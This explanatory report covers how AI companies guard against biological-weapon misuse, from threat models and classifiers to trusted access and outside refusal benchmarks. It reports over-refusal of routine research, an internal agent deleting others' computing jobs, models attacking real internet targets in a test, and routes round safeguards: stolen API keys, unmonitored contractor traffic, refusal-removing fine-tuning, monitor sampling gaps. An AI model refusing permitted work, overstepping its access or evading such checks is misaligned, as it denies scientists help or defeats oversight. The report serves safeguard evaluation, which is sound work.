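A threat model describes who might misuse a system and how. The one behind most of today's biology safeguards concerns a person or small group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a known weapon. Such an attacker would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

A simple calculation shows why this makes a universal jailbreak much more worrying than a single leaked answer. Suppose that a project has ten steps and that a novice has a 30% chance of completing each one. The numbers are invented, and the steps are independent. The chance of completing all ten is

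0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006, or about 6 in a million

If one leaked answer raises the chance at one step to 90%, the overall chance triples to about 18 in a million. If a universal jailbreak raises the chance at every step to 60%, the overall chance rises about a thousandfold, to about 6,000 in a million (0.6%).

The calculation is different for someone who can already do most of the work. A person with a 90% chance at each of nine steps and a 5% chance at the tenth would succeed about 1.9% of the time. One answer that raised the chance at the tenth step to 50% would raise the overall chance to about 19%. Because a single leaked answer could remove this person's main obstacle, a safeguard that stopped only universal jailbreaks would not be enough.

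OpenAI's own analysis partly supports this objection. It identified "critical steps" in making a weapon, where failure would stop a person or slow them down significantly. OpenAI also judged that helping experts with known threats was dangerous enough to guard against, although its formal threshold concerned novices. It still worries less about single leaks because it assumes an attacker needs repeated help, but it calls that assumption a hypothesis.

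Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on the experts' rubric, while those with unguarded versions of Claude scored 42% using Sonnet 4 and 63% using Opus 4. This suggests that fairly brief help can greatly improve a plan. But everyone in the Opus 4 trial still made critical errors, so a real attacker would probably have had to come back for more help.

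A plan is more useful if a novice can carry it out, which depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people rarely write down. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot study in which eight people attempted basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but both groups did surprisingly well. This could mean that practical skill is a smaller barrier than many experts assume, which would make a good plan from one session more dangerous. However, a study of eight people doing basic tasks is far too small to settle the question.

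OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, helped novices answer questions about making two dangerous biological agents. Contractors with backgrounds in sciences other than biology took one-hour quizzes with and without it. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one subject and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI cites this as evidence that novices gain little by piecing together permitted answers. However, the study was only large enough to detect a large effect, and a one-hour quiz is very different from a project lasting months.

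As models have become more capable, the threat has also become less limited to novices. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not give substantial help to a well-resourced team designing a *new* biological weapon. For that threat, Anthropic relied on monitoring its models' capabilities and mentioned classifiers only as a future option. By September, it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. Anthropic says this is why Fable 5 restricts a wide range of dual-use research, whereas the company's earlier classifiers were mainly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons.

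OpenAI is preparing for a similar change. Its next threshold for biology, which GPT-6 Astra has not reached, concerns an expert pursuing a new pathogen. OpenAI is developing four scenarios for that threshold and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. Experts may need only a few answers, so the reasoning about dozens of queries applies less well to them.

### Anthropic's layers

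Anthropic calls its stricter set of protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It first applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. One part of the standard covers misuse by users, and the other theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic interprets the misuse part of the ASL-3 standard as a duty to significantly obstruct the most likely routes to harm. It acknowledges that others could read the standard more strictly, as a duty to close every route. When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it aimed to end that. ASL-3 is therefore a more modest commitment than its wording, "robust to persistent attempts to misuse", might suggest.

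By February 2026, ASL-3 covered the recent Opus and Sonnet models. Haiku 4.5 and older models such as Sonnet 4 remained under ASL-2, which relies mainly on refusals, usage rules and channels for reporting problems. Anthropic considered these models too weak to add much risk even if someone had full access to them.

On ASL-3 models, refusals are only the first layer. Anthropic points out that many publicly known universal jailbreaks get past the refusals of most AI models, so the real-time classifiers have to stop people who use those jailbreaks. The classifiers also have to work wherever Anthropic sells its models, so the company regularly sends identical prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google cloud platforms, and checks that all three block the same content.

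Two further layers are meant to find jailbreaks that already work. The bounty pays outsiders who report them. Threat intelligence contractors search public forums and criminal markets for jailbreaks, people selling them, and leaked credentials that would give access to a less restricted model.

Anthropic's response to a jailbreak depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well the model still answers when jailbroken, and how much a fix would affect legitimate users. In 2025, Anthropic expected that it could often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months.

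The company predicted at the time that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a 90-day project, that would give an attacker at most 9 to 18 usable days. This would be a serious obstacle for someone who needs advice on the day an experiment fails, but a much smaller one for someone who can save up questions and ask them all at once. The value of rapid response therefore depends, like the rest of the threat model, on the assumption that attackers need sustained help.

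By February 2026, Anthropic still knew of no public universal jailbreak, so the prediction looks too pessimistic on that point so far. But it looks too optimistic about fixes, because jailbreaks that testers reported privately had taken longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped, and the company was still working on the most recent one.

In February 2026, Anthropic also reported that it had given less weight to offline monitoring, the search of stored conversations for jailbreaks, because the results were not "actionable enough to prioritize". Offline monitoring had been one of its main layers in 2025. But Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 traffic in June, and in September it called data retention necessary for safe access to its most advanced biology capabilities. These positions are compatible if stored records are more useful for investigating suspicious accounts than for finding new jailbreaks,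 but the company has not given that explanation.

All of these layers fail if someone steals the weights and runs the model without them. Anthropic believes its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, objects to excluding insiders because an outsider can often hack an employee's account. A company that is vulnerable to many insiders is therefore vulnerable to many outsiders too.

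In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that its models' overall contribution to catastrophic risk from known biological and chemical weapons was "very low but not negligible". This estimate is a judgement about several uncertain assumptions and is not based on a measured failure rate.

### OpenAI's filter and monitor

The card for ChatGPT agent gives test results for both stages of OpenAI's biology monitoring, the topic classifier and the reasoning model behind it:

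| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic classifier | Recognise biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Recognise dangerous biology in hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology text, accepting that it would also pass on a good deal of unrelated text. The monitor's test was much harder, consisting of jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version and borderline cases that biologists had labelled. About a third of what the monitor flagged in that test was acceptable.

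If both figures applied to the same dangerous exchanges and the errors were independent, the two stages together would catch

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80, or 80%

The model's refusals further reduce the number of dangerous answers that get out. Without the monitors, the model responded safely to 87.9% of challenging prompts from testers with relevant doctorates. If the layers failed independently, which is again a generous assumption, about 2.4% of such attempts would get past every layer. This estimate is rough, because each figure comes from a different test set and attackers look for prompts on which all the layers fail. But these were unusually hard cases, and the system would probably catch a larger share of ordinary attempts.

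In the newer design, used on GPT-6 Astra, some topic classifiers read the model's internal activations, and a flag from any topic classifier sends the exchange to the reasoning monitor. OpenAI reports that the monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. The monitor also blocks some dual-use help that the model itself would give, such as troubleshooting certain laboratory work.

The refusals have improved more clearly. The next table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on biology prompts, without the monitors.

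| Type of prompt | Desired result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe risk | Safe response | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual use | Safe response | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless | Not wrongly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Unsafe responses to the most serious prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while wrongful refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. That is a good trade if the prompts resemble what people ask. But harmless questions vastly outnumber dangerous ones in ordinary traffic, so the rise in wrongful refusals affects far more people.

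The difference is much larger on jailbreaks. OpenAI used other AI models to write a fixed set of attacks. Astra resisted 98.2% of those about severe biological risks, and GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, resisted 73.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 10.3%, but OpenAI had designed the attacks to beat earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the progress. Even so, refusals seem to be a stronger layer on Astra than they were on any model of 2025. Anthropic's earlier finding that a system's resistance depends mainly on its classifier may not hold for a model like this.

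OpenAI can also make refusals stricter for particular users. It trained Astra with a second, more cautious boundary for high-risk situations, where the model limits its answers to a wider range of dual-use questions. This is a useful alternative to a ban when the company has doubts about a user but cannot show that they mean harm.

### What Google and xAI disclosed

Stein-Perlman compared four developers in August 2025, soon after all of them said their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence for it. Google DeepMind had said it used classifiers but almost nothing else about them, not even whether they blocked dangerous answers.

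xAI had announced "filters" against biological and chemical weapons without explaining what they were or how well they worked. It also said that its models refused almost all harmful requests without any filter. Stein-Perlman doubted this, because xAI's model did not refuse direct requests about making a chemical weapon. He allowed that the company might have made its safeguards narrow on purpose.

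The comparison is now more than a year old. Google has since published research on activation probes, but that work concerns cyberattacks. In FAR.AI's test of July 2026, the models from Google and xAI, the two companies that had disclosed less, were far easier to break than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. However, a company can have good safeguards and say little about them.

### Trusted access

Classifiers can block information that biologists need for their work. Anthropic exempts some customers from its real-time classifiers after checking them by hand. In 2025, the company described checking whether customers were legitimate organisations, whether they followed its policies and how well they protected their information.

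One major life sciences company can use up to 10,000 exemptions. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that most other exemptions covered a few hundred users in total. The other large exemption is for a version of Claude on US government networks that handle secret information. Anthropic doesn't limit how many people can use it, because everyone on those networks already has a security clearance.

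Anthropic tightened its exemption rules in November 2025. Large organisations used to receive an exemption for all their employees, but now only employees who can show they need one receive it. Anthropic also began to assess whether an organisation's work, or its planned use of Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. This matters because a genuine organisation can still do dangerous research.

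Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now offers vetted professionals a more formal route. OpenAI has a similar programme for organisations, called Trusted Access for Biology Research. It checks the institution and the intended use, continues to monitor the account, and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Teran asked in 2025 how such vetting would admit qualified researchers while keeping security strict. The published criteria are still too general to answer this. An outsider cannot tell, for example, how many applicants a company rejects or how often it rechecks those it accepts.

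Exemptions give thieves a new reason to steal API keys, the secret codes that identify customers when their programs connect to a model. Anyone who steals an exempt customer's key may be able to use the model without the classifiers. Anthropic requires trusted customers to meet security standards, monitors their use and searches for leaked keys. It considers misuse of an exemption unlikely but "not implausible", and it expects to grant more exemptions over time.

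The number of exemptions makes a large difference. Suppose that each exempt user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing a credential to a thief, independently of the others. With 300 users, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 3%. With 10,000, it is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

Theft of AI credentials is common enough to take seriously, even though most thieves would have no interest in biology and might never learn that a stolen key was exempt. Anthropic describes a group of cybercriminals who stole a victim's AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

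### Reported cases of biological misuse

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. To its knowledge, no company had published such evidence before. None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos.

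One began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered a virus in ways that could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The research appeared to be civilian from the application, but it was to be done at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform hid where its traffic came from, and its developers had built their own version of fallback, which sent another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

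Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. The classifiers on stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher did all of it with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis, study design and other routine tasks. The case is fairly good evidence that the classifiers pushed a determined user towards weaker models. It also shows that the weaker models' safeguards did not stop the project.

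The classifiers had less effect in the other three cases. A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the research aimed to understand how a virus could be weakened, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers worked on toxins, largely with medical aims, and one told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic says its classifier mostly allowed the toxin work by design, because the classifier was meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

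These people were working scientists, several with state support, whereas the original threat model centred on a novice. Their requests resembled legitimate research because much of the work probably was legitimate. Anthropic picked the cases for being notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such work is. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

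In the toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, so it did not have to decide whether the research was hostile. It would have to decide that if a scientist in a permitted country asked the same questions. Anthropic concludes that in highly technical dual-use work, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that the most advanced biology capabilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users.

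The cases support this conclusion, though it also suits a company that is building such a programme. Checks on identity and institution would have given Anthropic information that the conversations lacked. They would not have settled every case, because a real scientist at a real institute can still do dangerous work, as most of Biopreparat's staff did without knowing it.

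## How biology safeguards score in outside tests

Most published figures on biology safeguards come from the companies that run them. Outside researchers have to test a service much as a customer uses it, by sending questions and recording the responses.

### What an outsider can see

A tester can usually tell whether a service answered, but often not which layer made the decision. When the programming interface reports a block, it could come from an input classifier, an output classifier or an activation probe, and all three look the same from outside, as LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* points out. (LatchBio makes software for biology research.)

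When a classifier blocks a request before the model replies, no one outside the company can tell whether the model would have refused it anyway. Outside tests therefore measure the whole service, as a student or an attacker would encounter it, and give only indirect evidence about the classifier.

### BioTIER

The broadest outside test is a set of 542 questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, which Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the questions by hand, and each question had to pass three rounds of review. The questions fall into three tiers:

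| Tier | Questions | Who should get an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe avoidance: narrow topics with the highest risk | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Dual-use research with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified scientists |
| Related biology: harmless questions, many on alarming subjects | 144 | Everyone |

Each model gets two scores. The first is the share it refuses of the 398 high-risk questions in the first two tiers, and the second is the share it answers of the 144 benign questions. A model that refused everything would get 100% on the first score and 0% on the second.

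Between April and July 2026, Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models from ten developers every question ten times. If the interface reported a block, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted on whether the reply contained the requested information. The three agreed on about 96% of the replies. A reply counted as an answer even if it included warnings or was wrong.

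Refusal rates on high-risk questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 73.4%, and three models from the French company Mistral refused about 10%. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused the most, at 47.1%.

Two smaller or older Claude models did much worse than the rest of the family. Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% and Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Neither has Anthropic's stricter ASL-3 protections. The gap fits Anthropic's view that classifiers provide most of the protection in this area, though the larger models may also have better refusal training.

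Over-refusal was much less common. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Their mistakes clustered in themes where a harmless question touches a dangerous subject. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Some of this over-refusal looks avoidable, since xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% of the high-risk questions in its first run and still answered more than 95% of the benign ones.

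A single theme, which the paper does not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the high-risk questions that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme. Competing companies most likely all missed it because their written policies omit it. If so, a more accurate classifier trained on the same policy would not help.

BioTIER measures how a service responds to a single, plainly worded request. It includes no jailbreaks or longer conversations. It also doesn't check whether an answer would help anyone, so a permissive model that knows little biology can get a terrible score without being very dangerous. Several AI companies and two philanthropic funders helped pay to develop the test. Marshall and colleagues report that the funders had no part in the questions, the analysis or the writing.

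The finding about open-weight models held for only a few months. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives BioTIER results for 13 open models. Three refused more than half of the high-risk questions: Muse Glimmer (77.1%), Reflection's own Beam (64.6%) and gpt-oss-120b (61.3%). The other ten refused at most 35.9%. Reflection was testing its own product, and the three models that graded the replies were among the 13 tested.

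The score for gpt-oss-120b was 14 points higher than in SecureBio's test, although the questions and the model's public weights were the same. The difference presumably came from the graders and the settings. A ten-point gap between two models therefore means little if different teams tested them.

### Scores that change after release

A company can change the safeguards on a closed model at any time without announcing it. On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues retested four models they had first tested in May, using the same questions and graders. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly and published the first results in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

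| Model | Period in 2026 | High-risk questions refused | Benign questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Almost unchanged |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% to about 80% | Up slightly |
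| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99% throughout | 37.3% to 56.7% |

The steady score of Opus 4.8 suggests that the test is repeatable, so the shifts of 12 to 28 points in the other three models probably reflect real changes. Google apparently added a classifier to Gemini or made an existing one stricter, since none of Gemini's refusals in May came from a block at the interface, but nearly all of them did by July. SecureBio also traces the autumn changes in Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 to such blocks.

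Opus 5.5 scored very low at first. Anthropic released it with safeguards similar to those on Claude Fable 5.1, so its safety margin was much wider than that of earlier Opus models. It answered about 54 of the 144 benign questions on 29 October and about 82 a week later. Some users of the Claude apps would have received a weaker model's answer to the roughly 62 it still refused.

This kind of paired result was missing when Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August. Refusals of benign questions fell by almost a third in a week, while refusals of high-risk ones barely moved. A company can evidently remove many false alarms without letting through more dangerous questions that are plainly worded. BioTIER cannot measure whether the narrower classifier resists jailbreaks as well as the earlier one.

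### Refusals of routine research

BioTIER's benign questions tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its high-risk ones, so a model could separate them partly by style. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such clues. They wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, asking for the same work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or a protein from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. They gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times, and a panel of other models graded the replies.

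Refusal rates ran from almost zero to about 95%. To measure how well a model tells the versions apart, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refuses everything gets a J of 0, as does one that refuses nothing. On the leaderboard of Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company where the team works, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.68 because it refused every dual-use prompt but also 32% of the benign ones. Grok 4.20 refused far less overall but scored higher, at 0.79, because it refused 82% of the dual-use prompts and only 3% of the benign ones. The ranking treats every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, although all of these prompts describe work that a legitimate laboratory might do. A yes-or-no score also misses partial help, and half of the 18 leading models often answered dual-use prompts with caveats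 and omissions.

*RefusalBench* uses single questions, but scientists increasingly give AI agents whole tasks with data files attached. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 107 tasks of this kind, written by 14 experts. Sixty-one are routine analyses adapted from published research, many containing alarming words. The other 46 are invented requests that read like ordinary research but hide a hazard, usually in the attached data. The team ran every task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. Of the 5,136 runs, 4,627 produced a usable verdict.

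The services refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Those that refused many tasks of one kind also refused many of the other, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that most of the safeguards were reacting to vocabulary. Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model started work. For example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused only 4%.

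The team wrote the hidden-hazard tasks to get past a check of the wording and chose routine tasks likely to trigger one, so a filter that reads only the prompt was bound to do badly. The test is good evidence that many blocks depend on wording, but weak evidence about how often real misuse gets through, since it doesn't show how common such concealment is. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that the routine tasks also carry some risk, and some companies may refuse them on purpose.

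*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* comes from LatchBio and American Wetware, two companies that would benefit if models refused fewer biology requests. In it, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". This background may have influenced which tasks the team considered routine, though it doesn't invalidate the figures.

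Leading models can sometimes recognize a harmful task even when it is worded neutrally. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of what AI agents can do in biology, included such a task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. LatchBio later found that an updated Grok 4.6 was the only model to refuse more than half of the hidden-hazard tasks while answering more than half of the routine ones. Nearly all of its refusals came from the model's own reasoning about the biology. LatchBio gave no exact rates or number of runs, and a model that refuses "more than half" could still miss many hazards. Still, the result suggests that the main model can catch hazards that a filter looking for suspicious words will miss.

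Individual scientists also report over-refusal. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked six models in September to research why a published method for preparing patient samples works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick scored their reports between 60% and 85%. As Constantinides says, this is an anecdote about one question, but it shows how a scientist without approved access may turn to another company's model after a false alarm.

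### Open-source classifiers on their own

Because companies don't let outsiders test their classifiers separately, LatchBio tested six that anyone can download. It took 33 hidden-hazard tasks and 40 routine ones from *BioSecBench-Refusal* and pasted the attached data into the prompt. It ran each classifier three times on each task and used the majority verdict.

Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazards, 25 of 33 (76%), but it also blocked 22 of the 40 routine tasks (55%). With so few tasks, the 95% interval for the 21-point difference runs from about 0 to 42 points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from flagging tasks without regard to danger. At the other extreme, NVIDIA's Nemotron guard caught 9% of the hazards and passed 88% of the routine tasks.

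A different threshold would not have helped Shieldstral, a new classifier from Mistral. In random pairs of one hazardous and one routine task, it gave the hazardous task the higher score only 41% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Lowering its threshold therefore blocked legitimate research faster than it caught hazards.

The categories that the classifiers assigned were often wrong too. Llama Guard applied its category for weapons of mass destruction to legitimate research 34 times and to actual hazards only 3 times. It caught most of the hazards under a category for abusing software tools, apparently because the prompts contained code or data files. It also put a diagnostic test for a dangerous disease in that category.

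Written reasoning helped OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard only a little. LatchBio gave it a biosecurity policy, and it discussed dual use in most of its verdicts, but it caught 8 of the 33 hazards and blocked 11 of the 40 routine tasks. It usually wrote more than twice as much when it judged a hazardous task correctly as when it got one wrong, but on routine tasks its longest reasoning tended to end in a false alarm. Longer reasoning seems to make this classifier more likely to flag a task without making it much better at judging biology.

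The task was nearly impossible for these classifiers because most of their developers had trained them on general harms, and recognising the hazard often meant analysing a long biological sequence without any tools. When one of the six, WildGuard, received such data, it sometimes repeated itself instead of giving a verdict. LatchBio presents the test as a study of one layer of protection. The test is poor evidence about the classifiers of Anthropic or OpenAI, which train theirs specifically on biology and also check the model's answers. The result matters more to a small company that runs an open-weight model and plans to protect it with a free classifier.

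### Persistence over several turns

None of these tests lets a person push back after a refusal. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers at the technology company Cisco got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give some information about biological weapons within five turns of conversation. The figure in the headline, which says attack success rates "hit 88%", comes from an earlier Cisco test of 15 models on harmful requests in general, published in May in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026).

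The 88% is the highest rate for any model in that test, not an average, and it does not measure how often a chatbot helps with biological weapons. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast reached that rate with its reasoning mode off, compared with 43.5% with it on. The lowest rate for any model was 7.9%. "Some information" about weapons could mean anything from a history lesson to a usable protocol, so the July result is weak evidence of uplift. It does show that a good score on single questions can overstate how well a service's safeguards work in conversation.

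### Why the tests disagree

The biggest source of disagreement is the definition of harm. BioTIER counts a refusal as correct when an unverified user asks for help with dual-use research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* includes published research with dual-use features among its routine tasks, so refusing such work raises the over-refusal rate. The same behavior from a service with a wide safety margin can therefore score well on BioTIER and poorly on *BioSecBench-Refusal*. Neither test can settle which definition is right, because that depends on how many legitimate scientists a company is willing to turn away to stop one attacker.

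The form of the prompts also matters. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about a fifth of BioTIER's benign questions. Weidener and colleagues report that its J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. If it still refused every dual-use prompt, as those versions did, it must have refused about three quarters of the benign ones. A request to design a protein evidently looks more suspicious to its safeguards than a question about biosafety does. Tasks for agents add another difficulty, since each exchange gives the classifier another chance to block. If it wrongly blocked 2% of exchanges independently, a task with 20 exchanges would hit at least one false alarm about a third of the time:

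1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The same model can also give different results depending on how people access it. A cloud platform may add its own content filter, and agent software sends its own instructions. Weidener and colleagues tested five models with several versions of the standing instructions. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 27 to 87 points. Such instructions influence a model but may have little effect on a separate classifier, so the small change for Claude is indirect evidence that classifiers produced most of its refusals.

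Finally, the tests date from different months. Both *RefusalBench* and the first BioTIER runs came before the launch of Fable 5. A researcher who chose a model based on the spring results could have found a very different service by the time their project began.

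## Where classifiers are missing, and what follows a break

Outside testers usually send their questions through the services that customers use, where the classifiers are running. But a classifier protects only the traffic it checks, and some traffic takes another route. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one such route had carried about 133 million exchanges over eleven months without the company's biology classifiers checking them.

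### The contractor gap

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. Anthropic gets many of these people from outside vendors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what Anthropic disclosed about these workers in its second Risk Report.

Anthropic first released a model with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. But until April 2026, those classifiers did not check anything contractors typed on their rating platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate fixed answers. Vendors had vetted these contractors, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even someone trying to make a known weapon. Such a person could probably have been hired by a vendor, for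 instance as a red-teamer.

The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags. If the classifiers had kept recording flags, someone might have noticed that flagged exchanges weren't being blocked. Instead, the only evidence was in the raw transcripts.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the period for harmful biology. It rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible dual use but no clear misuse.

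This is good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the 378. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were harmless, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be harmful, at the usual 95% confidence level. A malicious contractor would also have had good reason to choose red-teaming work, where harmful questions attract no attention.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Their shortness is not very strong evidence, since a person could spread a project over many short conversations, and 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of about 2,660 each. A search of the whole period turned up very little, which is more reassuring.

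Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk from known biological and chemical weapons. In February 2026, it rated that risk "very low", without considering possible misuse on the contractor platforms. It now rates the February risk as "low".

Anthropic also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps like this exist. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route without classifiers rather than a jailbreak. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, argues that an eleven-month failure that also stopped its own logging is serious whatever the review found.

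A few contractors found another unprotected route by exploiting a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key. They then used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, with no biology classifiers in place to block exchanges. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes.

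Anthropic could review the contractors' conversations only because it still had the transcripts. It keeps customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and then almost always deletes it. If a similar fault affected that traffic for eleven months before anyone reviewed it, Anthropic would already have deleted about nine-tenths of the transcripts.

### Traffic that monitors only sample

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use its models, mainly to catch models that misbehave. This monitoring is uneven. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor reads 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If the monitor samples exchanges independently at 0.2%, the chance that it reads any part of a task with 50 exchanges is

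1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 10%

Some internal work has no monitoring. In one case, an employee's agents ran without logging, and Anthropic found out about them because they deleted a large number of other computing jobs. The company believes the agent responsible meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check.

Testers sometimes remove classifiers to find out what a model can do without them. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models that had internet access and reduced safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes the company made after incidents in outside testers' environments. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices. It is also building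 controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### Models that leave their classifiers behind

A moderation classifier usually runs on the developer's servers, next to the model it guards. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The developer can include a classifier in the download, but users can leave it out. They can also remove an activation probe, because the main model does not need it to write an answer. The developer never sees the prompts, so it has no logs to review and no accounts to suspend. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer cannot withdraw the copies that people already have.

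A model's tendency to refuse is part of its weights, and some open-weight models refuse many dangerous biology questions. But users can weaken these refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that people could modify open-weight models in this way, or combine them with outside tools, to get around safeguards. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can add its own classifiers, but these don't cover copies running elsewhere.

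A closed model's abilities can also spread through distillation, in which someone trains another model on its answers. The copy may learn dangerous skills without inheriting the classifiers. To make Fable 5's output less useful for this, Anthropic summarises the model's reasoning and has a small model paraphrase much of the text Fable writes between uses of outside software. Anthropic tested these defences by fine-tuning other models on transcripts from its service. Those models learned clearly less about coding and hacking than they would have without the defences, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to bypass them.

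### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

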